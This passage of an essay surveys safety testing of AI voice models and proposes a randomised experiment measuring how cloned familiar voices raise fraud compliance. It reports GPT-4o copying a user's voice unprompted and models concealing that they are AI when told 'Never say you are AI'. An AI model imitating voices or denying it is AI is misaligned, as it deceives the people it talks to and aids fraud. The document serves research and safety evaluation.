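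OpenAI responded by training GPT-4o to use only preset voices it had made with actors. It also added a separate classifier that compares the model's speech with the chosen voice while the model is talking, and ends the conversation if they don't match. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation, including clips in which the model had copied a voice from its prompt. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false.

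The card doesn't give the number of clips in these tests, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If a classifier misses none of *n* clips, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 6% for 50 clips and 0.1% for 3,000. As with deepfake detectors, a much larger share of the alarms could be false in everyday use than in these tests, because real deviations are rare in everyday use.

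OpenAI scored most of its other speech tests from transcripts. Transcripts don't record how a voice sounds, so any test for unprompted imitation has to examine the audio.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's newer voice model, GPT-Live, can listen and speak at the same time. *Introducing GPT-Live* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model uses predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating real people. OpenAI has also watermarked supported audio from the model since 31 July 2026.

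The test results for GPT-Live are less informative than those for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried impersonation, scams and manipulation with the surrounding safeguards switched off. It describes voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default", but doesn't give the number of attempts or failures. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as areas of severe harm, but not persuasion by voice.

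Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reports results for three audio-task benchmarks but none for voice imitation. Its safety policies list six kinds of harmful content, which don't include fraud or impersonation. For the most severe risks, Google relies on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro because it considers Flash Live less capable. This is reasonable for dangers that depend on expert knowledge, but less convincing for imitation, since a model that is worse at science can still be better at imitating a particular person's voice.

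Microsoft sells a voice-cloning model that copies a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio, according to the *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026). Customers must apply for access and upload a recorded statement of consent from the speaker, a stricter check than the tick boxes Consumer Reports found at four companies in 2025. But the card includes no test of how often people mistake the clones for the real speaker, or of how easily someone could get past the consent check with a fake statement.

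Developers of speech models often report little about safety testing. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi et al., 2026) reviewed the documents for 38 models that accept speech and follow instructions, and found that only 11 documented a safety evaluation, even under a broad definition that included toxic language and fairness. Some benchmarks also treat imitation as a skill. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) includes role-play tasks that test how closely an assistant can imitate a voice. It adds rules on consent and calls for tests of cloning abuse, but a developer can raise a model's score by improving imitation without making it safer.

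### What governments test

In *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes more than 20,000 tests of 14 language models on romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. In these tests, 88.5% of responses scored low on whether a fraudster could use them directly. The few that looked ready to use came almost entirely from openly available models with weakened or missing safeguards. All of the tests used text, so they don't show how much faking an executive's voice would add to the risk.

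UK AISI's *RealityTest* collected 3,152 questions that people would use to find out whether they were talking to a machine. When asked directly, six speech models disclosed that they were AI in 10% to 57% of cases. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27% across all the text and speech models tested. Asking a suspicious caller "Are you a robot?" is therefore a poor way to check whether the caller is an AI.

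ElevenLabs has agreed to a three-year partnership with the UK government to study how well people recognise an AI agent in conversation and whether knowing that it is an AI changes what they do. The research could resolve some of the conflicting evidence on disclosure. It wouldn't show how much a familiar voice matters unless the researchers also varied whose voice the agent used.

### One clone, three listeners

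A better experiment would play the same voice clone to people with different relationships to the person cloned. Participants would sign up in pairs of friends of the same sex, similar age and similar accent, and everyone would record a voice sample. Researchers would then randomly choose some of the pairs and one person in each to clone.

Suppose it picks Anna, who signed up with her friend Beth. The researchers clone Anna's voice and assign five listeners:

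| Listener | What she hears |
|---|---|
| Anna | Clone of Anna (own-voice clone) |
| Beth | Clone of Anna (known-voice clone) |
| A stranger of Anna's sex, age group and accent | The same clone of Anna |
| Another such stranger | A human recording of Anna |
| Another such stranger | A generic synthetic voice |

The strangers come from pairs that the lottery didn't pick for cloning. The lottery makes the groups of listeners similar on average, so the researchers don't have to worry that, for example, more trusting people ended up with the familiar voices.

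Anna and the stranger who hears her clone listen to the same file, so comparing them separates the effect of hearing a voice like one's own from the effect of audio quality. Comparing Beth with that stranger isolates the effect of knowing the speaker. Beth may notice faults that the stranger can't, but this is part of what the experiment should measure, because a fraudster's victim could notice them too.

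Comparing the clone with the other two voices helps to explain how strangers respond. If more people comply with the recording of Anna than with her clone, cloning has made her voice less convincing. If more comply with the clone than with the generic voice, copying a real person has some advantage even when the listener has never heard of her.

Friends are better than siblings for this purpose. Sisters often sound alike, so a clone of her sister's voice would be familiar to Anna and also resemble Anna's own voice.

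### Keeping the words constant

All five listeners should hear the same request, at the same loudness and with the same telephone compression. For example, the caller could say that a study payment has failed and ask the listener to forward part of her fee to cover it. The caller gives no name and doesn't say "it's me", since a stranger couldn't plausibly say that.

Anna would record the human version only after her own session, so she doesn't know the script in advance. She and Beth should also take part at the same time so neither can warn the other.

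One script isn't enough to test how people react to an imitation. In the tests of AI disclosure, the phrasing of a question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in models' answers, while the choice of model explained 10% to 18%. People's reactions to a request may depend just as much on its wording. Using twenty scripts equally often in every group would reduce the chance that one odd sentence produced the result.

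The amount requested should vary as well. Each participant could receive $20 at the start, with half of the callers asking for $1 and the other half for $15. If a familiar voice makes participants more likely to give $1 but not $15, they may be giving mainly out of courtesy to a friend.

Some listeners to synthetic voices should also receive a notice before the call. Unlike the notices in earlier experiments, it should name the person whose voice the AI is copying. Anna would then learn that the voice is a copy of her own, and Beth would also learn whose voice was copied.

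Real impostors usually claim to be a specific person, so a follow-up study should add a name. Beth would hear "This is Anna" in either her friend Anna's cloned voice or a stranger's voice. Both versions use Beth's existing trust in Anna, so the difference in responses to them would show how much the voice adds to the name.

### Three separate outcomes

Researchers should measure compliance first by recording whether the participant sends the money before they ask her anything, because a question about the caller could make her suspicious. They should then ask how likely she thinks it is, from 0 to 100, that the request was genuine. They should ask who was speaking and whether the voice was human only after that.

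*Hello, It's Me* (2021) shows why all three are necessary. Researchers interviewed volunteers and had a synthetic voice stand in for one of the interviewers. No volunteer showed any suspicion during the conversation. Afterwards, one said the voice had obviously been fake, but they had learned from other deception studies to keep quiet. Another had found the voice weird but carried on because they trusted the researchers. Anyone who watched only their behaviour would have counted both as deceived.

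As in the Arizona phone experiment, these explanations came only after the researchers had revealed the trick. Asking about belief before revealing it would give more reliable answers.

The answers can also help explain why a clone worked. If Anna complies more often than the stranger but doesn't recognise her own voice, the resemblance probably influenced her without her noticing. If Beth thinks there is a 20% chance the request is genuine but pays anyway, she might have paid even if the fake had been more obvious.

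### Adding written messages

A text arm would test whether matching the reader's style has a similar effect. The wording has to change with the style, but the facts, the size of the request and the length of the messages should stay the same. This arm could use the four chatbots proposed earlier, which keep or change their style and follow either the reader or someone else.

Another pair of messages would test impersonation. Beth would receive a request under Anna's name, written either in Anna's style or in a neutral one. The researchers could use authorship verification to check that the imitation is closer to Anna's writing than the neutral message is.

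This arm needs far more people than earlier studies of style. Brandt and Wang planned their chatbot experiment to detect medium-sized differences in ratings, for which 162 participants were enough. With about 81 people per style, compliance would have to rise from 10% to about 27% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### How many participants

Suppose that 10% of people comply with a stranger's clone and 15% with a friend's. The number of people that each group needs is approximately:

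n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so chance alone would produce a "significant" difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 people per group.

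Testing five voices would therefore take about 3,400 people, fewer than the 4,100 in the survey of AI scam calls described earlier. Paying them $20 each would cost $68,000. Varying the size of the request doesn't raise the total, because half of each voice's listeners can get a request for $1 and the other half a request for $15.

Smaller effects require much larger samples. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 people per group. Testing several pairs of voices also increases the chance of a false positive, and a standard correction for three comparisons raises the required sample from 680 to about 910 people per group.

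Testing whether disclosure works increases the required sample size the most. Fraudsters don't announce that a voice is fake, so the 680 listeners in each group must receive no notice. To find out whether a notice completely removes a five-point advantage, researchers must compare the advantage with and without the notice. That takes about 1,250 people in each of four groups, or 5,000 for a single pair of voices. Detecting a notice that only halves the advantage would take about 21,000 people in total. A finding of "no effect of disclosure" from an experiment of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence that disclosure doesn't work.

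### Consent and harm

The experiment needs consent from two people for each familiar voice. Beth agrees to take part in a study that may deceive her, and Anna agrees that researchers may clone her voice and use it to deceive Beth. Anna should be able to refuse this and still take part as a listener.

When Savoldi and colleagues had 52 researchers record harmful requests for a safety benchmark, only half agreed to let the team publish their data. Some feared that listeners would connect their voices with the harmful content out of context. A study of imitation would create hundreds of voice clones that a fraudster could use to deceive the speakers' friends, so its researchers should store the clones securely, watermark them and delete them when the study ends. Other scientists could still check the results using the scripts, the answers and the similarity scores.

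Participants can agree to deception without knowing the details. At sign-up, the team could tell them that they will receive a misleading message sometime in the next month. The warning will make everyone somewhat more suspicious and probably lower compliance, but that is a reasonable drawback to accept to avoid deceiving people who never agreed to be deceived. The callers shouldn't mention accidents, kidnappings or arrests, and should ask only for money that came from the study.

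The researchers should debrief participants within minutes, explaining what happened, returning any money and telling Beth that Anna never made the request, so that the experiment doesn't damage the friendship. Both women can then withdraw their data. The team should also exclude people with a recent bereavement or experience of fraud, and agree in advance how many complaints or signs of distress would stop the study.

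### Laboratory calls and real pressure

The experiment by Bhatti and colleagues may understate the danger. They acknowledge that their listeners heard only the opening seconds of scam calls in a calm setting, while real callers adapt to the victim and increase the pressure. Fear may also make people worse at noticing a fake.

A laboratory study may overstate the danger of imitation. Volunteers expect a university to protect them from real losses, and they give up money they received ten minutes ago more easily than their savings. A volunteer who overlooked an interviewer's odd behavior because they trusted the researchers might have hung up on the same voice at home.

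The compliance rates are therefore poor forecasts of how many people would fall for a real fraud. The differences between groups are more reliable, because everyone takes part in the same artificial setting, but the pressure of a real fraud could change these too. If a caller frightens almost everyone into paying, a familiar voice can't increase compliance much.

Tests in workplaces would be more realistic. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails as training. With a manager's permission, a company could leave employees a voice message, in either the manager's cloned voice or a stranger's, asking them to approve a small invoice. Employees would feel ordinary work pressure, and no one would have to invent a family emergency. The company should promise not to punish employees who approve the invoice.

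### Repeating the test as models change

Voice models change too quickly for a full trial of every version. OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026, and by late November its *Deployment safety* page listed a system card for GPT-Live-1.1. Developers could first run a cheaper test, in which listeners decide whether a clone and a real recording come from the same person. They would repeat the full trial only if a new system's clones passed clearly more often than those of the last system tested.

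Software could do some of the screening of voice clones. The best model that Tang and Groh tested agreed with the majority of listeners more often than 72% of individual listeners did. But its judgments mostly reflect those of people who couldn't name the speaker, so a sample of the speaker's friends should still check the clones.

Every round should also include clones made with the same older system. If people become warier over the years, compliance will fall for the old clones as well as the new ones. Without this comparison, a developer could conclude that a new model is safer when the public has only become more cautious.

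### When a result should limit a release

A developer shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety. With 680 people per group and 10% compliance in both, the margin of error for the difference is about three percentage points. The clone could still raise compliance by three points, or 30,000 more victims for every million people fraudsters reach.

A safer rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Before the trial, the developer and an outside body agree on the largest increase in fraud they would accept, such as two percentage points. The developer then releases the cloning tool without special restrictions only if the upper end of the margin of error for the measured increase is below that limit. If the cloned voice makes no difference, the trial needs about 3,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard. The two-point limit is a judgment about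 how much fraud is tolerable, which an experiment cannot determine.

The trial should include the best free cloning software, to test whether the developer's clones persuade more people than free ones do. If they don't, the developer has a point that limiting one more tool would achieve little, since people can already use the free software. Even then, a tool that is cheaper or easier to use could bring in new fraudsters, which a test of persuasion can't detect.

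A model that fails a test doesn't have to be banned, because a company that runs it on its own servers can require recorded consent, limit who has access and withdraw access after misuse. The company can't do any of this once people have downloaded the model, so the strictest limit should apply to releasing the model for download.

Clones of a customer's own voice need a different rule, because an honest company might use them to sell things. If customers are still more compliant after being told whose voice they are hearing, labelling isn't enough protection, and the company should use a customer's voice only if the customer chooses it.

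The limit for unprompted imitation should be a maximum failure rate. More than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT, including those who only dictate. If each had one conversation that week and the model copied the user's voice undetected in one conversation per million, this would happen to about 150 people a week. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million varied test conversations with no failures. That is too many for people to listen to, but software can run the conversations and compare the voices automatically, with people checking a sample.
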